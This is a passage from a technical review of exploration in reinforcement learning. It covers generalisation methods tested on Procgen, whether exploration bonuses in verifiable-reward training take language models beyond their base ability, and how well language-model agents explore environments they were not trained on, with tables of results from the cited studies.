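| Heist | 2.4 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
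| Miner | 7.8 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 2.9 | 13.3 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 6.0 | 22.1 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 31.0 | 49.6 |

The two methods succeed in almost opposite places. ExpGen does best in the mazes, where EDE is worse than plain PPO, and EDE does best in the action games. (ExpGen's gain on StarPilot cannot come from exploring, because that is one of the five games where a single vote was enough.)

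Jiang and colleagues blame EDE's failures on the trouble that algorithms of its type have with long-range planning. That explanation fits Miner, where EDE scored only 1.1 even on the training levels, but it fits Heist less well. On Heist, EDE scored about the same as PPO on the training levels (7.2 against 7.1) but did worse on new ones, so exploring the training levels widely had not given it a policy that transferred.

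A second possible explanation for EDE's successes, raised by Jiang and colleagues themselves, is that better exploration simply leads to better training, and a better-trained agent does better everywhere. On Dodgeball, EDE did score higher than PPO on the training levels (15.9 against 5.3). But EDE also kept 84% of its training score on new levels, while PPO kept 30%, so better training is probably not the full explanation. The comparison isn't conclusive, because EDE and PPO differ in much more than how they explore.

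### Irrelevant states as data augmentation

An agent could pass the test in the grid example without generalising. The test began in a square that the agent could have visited in training, so learning the right move in every square would be enough. This wouldn't work in a new maze. In *Exploration Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) therefore separated reachable states, which some policy could encounter in training, from unreachable ones. They asked why exploring reachable states should help with unreachable ones.

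Their first argument covered environments whose versions differ only in where the agent starts. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) extends it to any environment where the agent can see everything that affects the outcome. If the walls and the goal are on the screen, two different mazes are two starting screens in one large environment.

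One proposed answer draws on data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training examples so that a network learns which details don't matter. In the example given, an agent must reach a goal in the middle of a cross-shaped grid. Each of the four training versions has a different background colour and starts the agent in a different arm. An agent that starts at the top must go down, while one that starts on the left must go right. On the best routes, colour perfectly predicts the correct action, so an agent can solve all four versions by learning which action goes with each colour. A PPO agent learned the four versions perfectly but could not reliably solve the task on a white background.

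If the agent also explores the other arms, it sees every arm in every colour, which makes 16 combinations instead of 4, so colour no longer predicts anything. The extra states are irrelevant to the training score, but they work like copies of the same picture in different colours. An agent trained on them did much better on white.

### The cost in wrong targets

Extra states help less if the agent learns the wrong thing about them. Many algorithms, including DQN, the standard Atari method, train the value of an action towards a target:

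$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \, Q(s', a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy would take there. Suppose exploration leads the agent into a dead end, where the network estimates the best action's value at 0.8 when its true value is 0.3. With no reward on the way and $\gamma = 0.99$, the step into the dead end gets a target of 0.79 instead of 0.30. The agent would correct the estimate if it tried that action, but an exploring agent often does something else, and later updates spread the error to earlier steps.

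Weltevrede and colleagues tested DQN in Four Rooms, a small grid world in which the doorways, goal and starting point vary. They calculated the true value of every state and compared it with DQN's estimates. When they added a small share of random moves to the training data, DQN's training score hardly changed and its score on new layouts rose slightly, but the average error in its value estimates also rose. They suggest that inaccurate training targets undo part of the benefit, because a network trained to fit them may learn new spurious correlations.

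Their method, Explore-Go, tries to get the extra states without the errors:

1. At the start of each training episode, it draws a number of steps between 0 and a maximum, which was 50 in the main Four Rooms tests.
2. For that many steps, a separate policy explores and ignores the task reward.
3. The task agent takes over and treats the current state as the start of its episode.
4. The task agent learns only from what happens after the handover.

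The task agent then follows its own policy from the unusual starting point, so it learns what its own choices lead to and its targets become more accurate. The name Explore-Go reverses that of Go-Explore, which returns to a known place before exploring. The method changes only where episodes start, so unlike EDE-style continued exploration, it also works with algorithms such as PPO that must learn mostly from their own recent behaviour.

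Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 Four Rooms layouts and tested them on 200 others that the agents could not reach during training. Explore-Go raised the test scores of both DQN and PPO, even though it lowered PPO's training score. The team counted the exploration steps in the training budget, so the agents did better on the test layouts despite learning from less data.

Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with continued exploration, using an agent that combined DQN, a count-based bonus and EDE's idea of parallel copies with different coefficients. This agent tried a larger share of all states and actions than Explore-Go did, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse on new layouts. Raising ordinary DQN's bonus coefficient from 0.01 to 0.5 had a similar effect. When the task agent in Explore-Go also learned from the exploring steps, its error rose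 and its test score fell, although it had more data.

Coverage alone therefore doesn't determine how well a policy transfers, at least in this grid world. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't fully isolate the effect of wrong targets. They also tested only one component of EDE, so the experiment doesn't show that Explore-Go would beat full EDE on Procgen.

Results elsewhere were mostly positive. In VizDoom, agents trained with the goal in one of 4 places and were tested with it in one of 14. Explore-Go hardly changed the training score but significantly improved the test score. In one of two simulated control tasks, it clearly helped when the agent learned from images. When the agent received positions and speeds as numbers, the gain was slight and possibly due to chance. A short list of numbers contains fewer irrelevant details that an agent could learn to rely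 on than an image does, which would explain the difference, but the two experiments also differed in how many versions of the task they used for training.

### When more exploration should not help

Jiang and colleagues accept that exploration helps only if the versions share the right structure, but add that "it should not hurt" otherwise. The experiments on wrong targets cast doubt on this. Exploring also uses training steps, and when the exploring phase in Explore-Go was too long, the test score began to fall.

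Both arguments also imply limits on how much wider exploration can help. If none of the training levels contains a key, exploring them will not teach the agent what a key does. If a designer can generate a fresh level for every episode, the best routes alone will vary enough to break most coincidences between colour and action, so detours add less. Detours also have little to correct in an environment with few irrelevant details.

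Exploring in the new level has different limits. ExpGen explores only when its networks choose different actions, so it won't recover if they all choose the same wrong one. Zisselman and colleagues also warn that where one wrong action could cause a disaster, an agent needs some check on exploration at test time. They suggest having the networks also vote on which actions are unsafe.

### Separating the two explanations

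Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploration transfers because an exploring policy ignores the reward, and so cannot memorise where each training level's goal is. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) tests a related idea with human players, using 4,000 demonstrations on 200 levels of Maze and Heist. Some players saw the whole level, while "blindfolded" players saw only their immediate surroundings and had to search. Networks were then trained to copy each kind of demonstration, all with a view of the full screen. The networks that copied blindfolded players did better on new levels. The result was the same for a robot arm inserting pegs into holes, where the blindfolded demonstrators could not see the shape of the hole.

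The accompanying theory limits how much performance a copy can lose. The part of the limit that concerns new tasks grows with

$$\sqrt{I/m}$$

where $I$ is the amount of information about the particular task that the demonstrator uses and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated. To halve this part, a designer can collect four times as many tasks or hide three quarters of the information. This helps only if the blindfolded demonstrator can still do the job.

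The experiment supports the view that searching is harder to memorise, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation. A player who has to search also walks through more of each maze, so a network that copies the player trains on more states.

A further experiment could test whether the benefit comes from the wider range of states or from the habit of searching. Players who can see the whole maze would start from places the blindfolded players had reached and go straight to the goal. A network trained on these demonstrations would get much the same states, but with examples of solving the maze instead of searching it. If it did as well on new levels as a network trained to imitate the blindfolded players, the wider range of states would explain the benefit. If it did clearly worse, the habit of searching would matter in its own right.

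The equivalent experiment in reinforcement learning would train ExpGen's ten voting networks on Procgen's Maze with and without Explore-Go, then test both groups with and without the exploring policy as a fallback. Existing results come from different games and algorithms, so they cannot show whether the two methods' benefits add together. The experiment would test whether agents trained with Explore-Go still need to search in unfamiliar mazes. If they don't, designers could avoid the risks of exploring after training.

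## Can exploration bonuses take language models beyond their base ability?

A game-playing agent usually starts by acting at random, so it has to learn everything it can do. A language model has already learned a great deal from text, and may solve a hard problem once in a hundred attempts before any reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model on answers that a program can check, can then raise its score by making it produce its existing solutions more reliably, or by leading it to solutions that it would practically never have produced. Designers who add exploration bonuses usually hope for new solutions, but many of these bonuses mainly preserve variety that the base model already had.

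### Why entropy collapses

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 60% of its attempts and by geometry in 10%, and fails in the rest. A group of 16 answers contains about ten that use algebra and one or two that use geometry, and nearly one group in five contains no geometry. GRPO gives every correct answer in a group the same advantage, so it strengthens algebra about six times as often, and algebra becomes more common in the next group. After many rounds the model may use only algebra, even though both methods earn the same reward.

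The same thing happens with individual tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* cites theoretical work that traces most of the entropy collapse to tokens with a high probability and a high advantage. Some fall in entropy is desirable, since a model that has learned the right answer should be more certain of it. The fall is harmful when the model loses alternatives that would have solved other problems or that later training could have built on.

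Low entropy also slows learning. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proves that, for the usual kind of policy,

$$\lVert \nabla J \rVert \le 2H$$

where $H$ is the policy entropy and $\nabla J$ is the gradient of the expected reward, which tells training how to change the model. At an entropy of 0.05, the gradient cannot exceed 0.1, however many problems the model still gets wrong.

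### The evidence that training only sharpens

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training on 2,000 mathematics problems. The new problems in the table are 821 others from the same collection.

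| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model solved new problems almost three times as often on a single attempt, but it could solve about 43 fewer within 256 attempts. Most of that loss came after step 150, by which point the model had already made most of its single-attempt gain.

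On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, and concluded that the base model could easily have written them, though they checked this on only two problems. The trained model's lower entropy explains part of the gap. When they raised its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

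Their explanation is that pretraining both makes exploration possible and limits it. Most answers that depart from the habits a model learned from text are nonsense and get no reward, so training keeps strengthening what was already there. A similar base model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its original version at every $k$ they tested, so the limit is not in the network itself.

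*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the model's internal representations. It finds that training changes the model's final choice of output but not how it represents arithmetic errors.

However, the base model's apparent limit depends on $k$. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, 256 attempts will all fail 77% of the time, so the base model can sometimes solve problems that seem beyond it. Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. The dispute is therefore about what a model can solve in a practical number of attempts.

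### New solutions that the average hides

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated chance of at least one success in 256 is

$$1 - (7/8)^{256} \approx 1 - 10^{-15}$$

Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model's answers on fewer methods. Most ordinary training is on problems like this one.

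Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. Some test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

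They also trained a version only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal in that case, but their method gives each wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes those answers less likely. Training on these problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks. This is good evidence that the overall decline comes from what designers choose to train on and isn't inevitable.

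The full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by how much pass@k could still rise if the model improved further on it. The table compares it with the base model and with REINFORCE, a standard training algorithm.

| Benchmark | pass@1, base | pass@1, gating | pass@256, base | pass@256, REINFORCE | pass@256, gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
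| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Gating clearly prevents the losses. The evidence that it takes the model beyond its base ability is much weaker, because the only sizeable gain at 256 attempts is on AIME 2025, where ten percentage points is three problems.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses occur mainly on problems the base model rarely solves, because training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it samples the right one. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that models also forget solutions they learned during training. In mathematics, replaying past successes preserved these solutions better than penalising drift from the starting model.

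Gating improved average pass@$k$ on MATH-500 at every $k$ from 1 to 256. The subtitle of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price", is therefore too strong as a claim about benchmark averages.

### Problems the base model never solves

A harder test is to train on tasks where the base model has no successes. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) does this with a family of programming puzzles. GRPO made no progress when the reward required passing every test, since no program did. Rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed led to some improvement, but this soon levelled off. When the reward then switched back to requiring every test, the model found full solutions, and training on them raised pass@k by nearly 100 percentage points.

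This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base does in practice. But the result depended on partial credit, which is easy to give for a program with many tests and hard for a mathematics problem with one final answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum (a planned sequence of training problems) can also take a model beyond its base ability.

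Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that longer training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* cites work by Liu and colleagues for this argument. But in the table above, pass@256 kept falling as training went on, so the length of training cannot be the whole explanation.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to a model partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 improved on school mathematics problems. When the same model was first trained on worked examples, reinforcement learning only sharpened its existing abilities. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent solved questions its base model had failed in all 16 attempts, though a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail all 16 attempts 44%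 of the time.

### Why a plain entropy bonus misfires

If training makes a model too certain, the obvious remedy is to reward uncertainty. An entropy bonus does this by adding $\beta H$ to the objective at every token. Such bonuses are common in games and robotics, where an agent has few possible actions and most of them do little harm. But a language model chooses among 100,000 or more tokens, and at most points in a text nearly all of them are wrong.

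Suppose a model is certain of its next word, and training moves 1% of the probability elsewhere. If that 1% goes to one sensible alternative, the entropy rises from 0 to

$$-0.99 \ln 0.99 - 0.01 \ln 0.01 \approx 0.06 \text{ nats}$$

If it is spread evenly over 100,000 stray words, each gets a probability of one in ten million, and the entropy rises to

$$-0.99 \ln 0.99 - 0.01 \ln 10^{-7} \approx 0.17 \text{ nats}$$

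The bonus is therefore three times as large for the useless change. If every step has a 1% chance of producing a stray word, a 1,000-word answer contains no stray words with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 4 in 100,000.

Real models behave much as the example assumes. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, examined a model with a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens and found that, on average, fewer than five had a probability above one in a million.

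Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, tested how the damage from an entropy bonus grows with answer length. They trained a small model on competition mathematics and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. When answers were limited to a short length, a small bonus raised accuracy on both. Once the limit for mathematics reached 4,096 tokens, every bonus coefficient they tried lowered accuracy. On Countdown, with a limit of 512 tokens, a coefficient of 0.01 reduced accuracy from 64% to about zero.

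The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, since a model can sometimes recover from a stray word. Huang and colleagues also excluded unlikely words when they tested the models, so much of the harm probably arises during training, when the model samples from its whole vocabulary and learns from the spoiled answers.

### Keeping uncertainty among sensible words

Huang and colleagues address this by rewarding entropy only within a trusted set of words. At each step, their method takes the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least 99%, rescales those probabilities to add up to 1, and rewards the entropy of the result. If one word already has 99%, the set contains only that word and the bonus is zero. In the stray-word example, the method would reward neither change.

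On a model with 7 billion parameters, ordinary training scored 73.5% in mathematics and 72.4% on Countdown. A plain entropy bonus scored 73.7% and 72.6%, and the trusted-set method scored 74.3% and 75.3%. The gains are modest, and they were measured on single attempts, so they aren't direct evidence of whether training can take a model beyond its base ability. The trusted-set method also can't recover an idea once its first word has dropped out of the trusted set.

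KL-Cov, a method by Cui and colleagues, instead restrains training on tokens that have both a high probability and a high advantage, which cause most of the collapse. *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training library verl, reports that KL-Cov raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 45.8% to 52.2%. The gain is not reliable, though. When Hu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with KL-Cov, it averaged 39.3%, compared with 41.2% for plain GRPO.

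Their own method adds a random number from 1 to 10 to half of the training prompts. It rewards the model for confidence when the prompt includes a number, and mildly rewards variety when it doesn't. Different numbers come to produce different lines of reasoning, much as DIAYN's labels produce different skills, so the variety is between whole answers rather than individual words. Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were 0.2 to 4.0 points higher than with GRPO, depending on the model.

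### Paying for new solutions

A novelty bonus for whole answers has a different problem, which is that there are far more ways to be wrong than right. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, therefore pay for novelty only when the answer is correct:

$$b(y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \text{similarity to the closest other answer} & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

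A separate small model measures similarity by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A correct answer with a similarity of 0.95 to an earlier one gets a bonus of 0.05, and one with a similarity of 0.6 gets 0.4. The method adds this bonus after GRPO has calculated the advantages. If all the answers in a group are correct, GRPO's advantages are zero and the model learns only from the novelty bonus.

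The bonus doesn't help on problems that the model always gets wrong. For those, ExTra has the model continue from a promising partial solution, an idea close to Go-Explore's archive. It chooses the partial solution that the model wrote with the least uncertainty. Low uncertainty correlates only weakly with later success (about 0.23), but it beat 20 other measures.

Over six mathematics benchmarks, the full method raised average pass@1 from GRPO's 47.1% to 52.0% and pass@16 from 66.4% to 73.2%. The novelty bonus alone reached 51.1% and 70.6%. Restarting from partial solutions without the bonus slightly raised pass@1 but lowered pass@16, probably because the model kept continuing from similar places. A second model gained 1.0 point at pass@1 and 2.6 at pass@16. These comparisons are with GRPO and stop at 16 attempts, so they show that the bonus limits the damage from sharpening, but not that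 it takes the model beyond its base ability.

Song, Kempe and Munos count final answers in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025). A mathematics problem may have endless possible solutions, but the model usually gives only a limited number of different final answers. The bonus is

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$. This is the old count bonus applied to answers, so an answer seen 100 times earns 0.1. Since a model could collect the bonus by writing random numbers at the end of its usual reasoning, training ignores the answer's own tokens when it updates the model and changes only the reasoning that led to them. The bonus does pay for rare wrong answers. That can help the model abandon a popular mistake, but it does nothing for variety among solutions with the same answer.

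*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls et al., 2025) measures novelty using the model's internal representations. As described in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which adopts the bonus for tasks without checkable answers, the method averages the numbers in the model's last layer over all the words of an answer, compresses the average to 256 numbers, and applies the same kind of elliptical formula as E3B to the group of answers. For example, with unit-length representations and $\lambda = 1$, if seven of eight answers have the same representation and the eighth is perpendicular to it, the seven each earn a bonus of 0.125 and the eighth earns 0.5.

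This method doesn't need a second model to judge similarity, and a good representation should place two phrasings of the same argument close together. But an answer can also be unusual because it is confused, and the formula alone does not distinguish confused answers from insightful ones.

### Training for the best of several attempts

Designers can also train directly on pass@k, without measuring novelty. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) explains that each answer then gets credit for how far it beats the best of $k-1$ others. With right-or-wrong rewards, a correct answer gets credit only from sets in which all the others are wrong.

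For a group of 16 answers and $k = 4$, a correct answer's credit is the share of sets of three other answers from the group that contain no correct one. A lone correct answer earns 1. If four of the 16 are correct, each earns 0.48, and if twelve are correct, each earns less than 0.01. Problems that the model already solves often therefore have little effect on training, much like under Chen and colleagues' gating.

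These credits are never negative, which makes training noisier than it needs to be. Takashiro and colleagues subtract a baseline so that the credits average exactly zero in every group. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by 5.2% on one model and 2.4% on another, relative to an earlier pass@k method without the baseline. A group with no correct answer still gives no signal, so the objective can't help a model find its first solution to a problem, though it can protect rare solutions.

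### Exploring strategies instead of words

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest results in taking language models beyond their base ability. The researchers train models as agents, which act over several steps, and have them explore by writing strategies in plain language. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy at a high sampling temperature, then chooses the action at a lower one. After a failure, it may see the failed strategy and any error messages, criticise the strategy and propose a different one. After a success, it may see the strategy that worked and look for a variation on it.

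In one task, an agent on a phone had to save a note as a .txt file. In 16 attempts with ordinary sampling, the agent tapped slightly different points on the file name, which doesn't change the file type. When the attempts used different strategies, the taps were spread across the dialogue box, and one opened the menu for changing the file type.

On 606 hard programming problems, the base model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts, and doubling the number of attempts no longer helped. The best competing training method reached 64%. Strategy-Guided Exploration solved 73% on a single attempt, about 24 more problems than the base model solved in 2,048. A bonus based on random network distillation did worse than plain GRPO.

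The comparison with the base model uses training problems, and it is not entirely equal because the base model's attempts were independent, whereas the trained model could learn from its earlier failures and their error messages. The new solutions are still real, but this difference suggests that feedback may matter as much as variety. The method isn't strictly an exploration bonus, since it adds nothing to the reward. *RL Grokking Recipe* also went beyond its base model's ability by using more information from failures, in its case through partial credit. There is no comparable evidence for any of the pure novelty bonuses above.

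The gains did carry over to new tasks in the same environments. The table gives success rates on a single attempt.

| Environment | Base model | GRPO | Strategy-Guided Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone apps | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household tasks | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Calling software tools | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The method relies on the model's ability to plan. In a test on particularly hard programming problems, it helped models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but made almost no difference to one with 600 million.

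### When people judge the answers

Many tasks have no checkable answer, so designers train a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Here exploration means trying answers unlike those that people have already compared. An optimistic method assumes an answer is good until someone has judged it. Training usually also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, which can undermine the optimism.

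A simple version shows how. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best score that any policy can achieve under an assumed reward function $r$ is

$$J^*(r) = \beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability of writing answer $y$. An optimistic learner favours reward functions that make $J^*$ large. Suppose two answers that nobody has judged have the same assumed reward, and the reference model writes one 20% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. Slightly raising the reward of the common answer increases $J^*$ 200 times as much, so the optimism goes mostly to answers the model would have written anyway.

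Li, Oh and Li (2026), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, show that existing bonuses have this kind of bias under a whole family of such penalties. Their General Exploratory Bonus counteracts the bias by adjusting the reward according to the reference model's probabilities. They report consistent improvements over other methods with several models and penalties. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses the same need with an elliptical bonus on the model's internal representations, which is larger for pairs of answers unlike those already compared. Neither result settles the dispute about reasoning, because a model can raise its preference score by choosing better among answers the base model already gives.

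### Gains on other subjects

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from testing models on the subject they were trained on, usually mathematics. A gain on a new mathematics benchmark shows that the model has done more than memorise its training problems, but even this transfer is limited. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the last 300 training steps raised pass@1 by 16.4 points on the training problems and by 3.2 points on new ones.

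Tests outside mathematics are rare. For four of the methods above (gating, KL-Cov, novelty for correct answers and pass@k training), the reported scores are all in mathematics. Random numbers in prompts were also tested on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where the model scored 36.9% before training, 37.6% after GRPO and 40.9% with the random numbers. Its pass@8 also rose from 48.8% before training to 52.0% with the random numbers. Huang and colleagues also tried trusted sets on general instructions, where a model of people's preferences scored the answers, and Strategy-Guided Exploration was tested in four environments. But both teams trained separately for each task or environment, so neither tested whether exploring in one helps in another.

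*Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more deliberate test. Its method encourages a model to move away from answers its previous version favoured. It beat the strongest alternatives by 1.0 to 1.3% on three benchmarks close to its training data, and by an average of 1.5% on five tasks outside it. This is a good sign that the benefit extends beyond the training data, but the effect is small, and the average doesn't show how well the method worked on a particular subject, such as science.

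## Do language-model agents explore in environments they were not trained on?

An agent looking for a mug in an unfamiliar kitchen, or for a setting in an app it has never opened, must first explore to find out what is there, whereas a mathematics problem usually contains everything a language model needs to solve it. Designers can train agents to explore in environments they have built, but a useful agent will spend most of its time in others. Four studies report that agents trained to explore do better on tasks or in environments that were new to them. A fifth found that agents often come across the complete solution to their task but don't open it.

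### Training on nine kinds of game, testing on a tenth

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built ten groups of text tasks: twenty questions, guessing a city, Wordle, Mastermind, Battleship, Minesweeper, customer service, a murder mystery, a puzzle about the hidden rule behind rows of 0s and 1s, and a bandit problem. In each, the agent has at most 6 to 21 turns, depending on the group, to find out something it doesn't know.

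The PAPRIKA training method has no exploration bonus. A language model with 8 billion parameters attempts most training tasks 20 times, at a high sampling temperature so that the attempts differ. The model first learns to imitate its own successes. It then trains on pairs of attempts at the same task, which makes the quickest success more likely and a randomly chosen worse attempt less likely. A model that asks informative questions usually finishes sooner, so this training favours good exploration without measuring it. Training on all ten groups of tasks raised the average success rate by 47% of its original value.

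To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues trained the model on nine groups of tasks and evaluated it on the tenth. In the bandit group, the agent presses buttons 20 times and then has to name the one that gives a reward most often. Training on the other nine groups raised its success rate there from 42.25% to 62.25%, but similar training hardly helped on Mastermind. They don't expect transfer to every new group, though they think that training on more groups would improve it.

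Some of the bandit gain may come from better formatting rather than better exploration. In this group a badly formatted answer counts as a failure, and the agent has to get the format right on 21 turns in a row. A model that gets it right on 98% of turns would fail about a third of its games on formatting alone. Several of the other groups use the same format, so training on them could remove these failures without teaching the agent which buttons to press.

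Practice at long conversations does not explain the improvement, because training the same model on 100,000 ordinary chats between people and a chatbot made it much worse at these tasks. PAPRIKA also reduced the number of turns the model needed in the task groups it had trained on, which formatting alone would not obviously do.

### Three tries at a household task

LaMer, the method introduced in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gives an agent up to three tries at each training task and credits early tries with later rewards, so that a failed try can be worth making. An action at step $t$ of try $n$ gets the credit

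$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the try, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the return of a later try, and $N$ is the number of tries. The default $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 0.6. If the agent fails twice and then earns a reward of 1, the first try gets a credit of 0.36 and the second gets 0.6 (ignoring discounting within tries), whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would give both tries zero.

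After each failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Training gives each reflection the reward that the agent earns on its next try, so the agent also learns to write useful reflections.

LaMer's results on Minesweeper look like those of an agent that has learned to explore first. It solved 44.1% of boards on the first try and 74.4% within three, while the best ordinary training method solved 52.0% on the first try and 55.1% within three. Ordinary training would therefore have been better for an agent that got only one try.

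The transfer test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Agents trained on placing, examining, cleaning and heating objects, and were then tested on two kinds of chore they had not trained on.

| Chore | No training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and put it away | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Put away two objects | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

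Ordinary training improved the success rate by about 15 percentage points on each chore, so some transfer occurs without any special incentive. LaMer added another 23 and 14 points on the two chores. But the new chores closely resemble the ones used in training. Cooling a potato in the fridge differs from heating it in the microwave by little more than the appliance, and the rooms and commands are the same. These results are good evidence for transfer to new tasks in the same environment. The paper claims little more than that, describing transfer to harder versions of an environment and to "relatively similar domains".

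### Rewarding coverage

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, reward exploration directly. For each environment, they use the game's internal state to list checkpoints, which are places to reach, objects to find and actions that work, such as opening a particular drawer. The agent then explores without a task, and its coverage is the share of checkpoints it reaches. A program measures this by matching the game's messages against the list, so no language model has to judge how interesting the exploration was.

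The first experiment measured how well existing models explore when told only to learn about their surroundings, with up to 100 steps in each environment. The environments were ALFWorld, a simulated house; ScienceWorld, a simulated setting for simple science experiments; and TextCraft, a crafting game with hidden recipes. After each session, the exploring model wrote notes for a small model, Qwen3-4B, which then attempted a task. The table gives averages over the three environments.

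| Explorer | Coverage | Change in the small model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B trained on task reward only | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

Training on the task reward alone reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage by about a third. Most of the loss was in ScienceWorld and TextCraft, while coverage in ALFWorld fell only from 35.5% to 32.8%. Qwen2.5-7B's average coverage fell from 22.2% to 12.6%. In one bedroom, an agent trained this way looked at the opening description and immediately said that it had finished exploring.

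Ye and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, without training it further, and it covered almost everything in the environments. This shows that a model can explore these environments thoroughly without having earned coverage rewards in them, though it doesn't show whether Anthropic's own training had rewarded exploration.

To improve the smaller models, Ye and colleagues trained them using GRPO with two kinds of attempt. In task attempts, the agent earns a reward for success. In exploration attempts, it has no task and earns a reward for coverage. Training alternates between the two, with five task attempts for each exploration attempt. GRPO needs the rewards in a group to differ, and coverage usually does even when no attempt would have solved a task.

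Their "explore-then-act" procedure also changes how agents work after training. The agent explores for a fixed number of steps before it receives its task. It writes notes on what it has learned, such as where things are and which commands fail, and then reads them while doing the task. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average success rate with and without the exploration phase.

| Training reward | Straight to the task | Explore first |
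|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Task only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Coverage only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Task and coverage | 77.2% | 79.5% |

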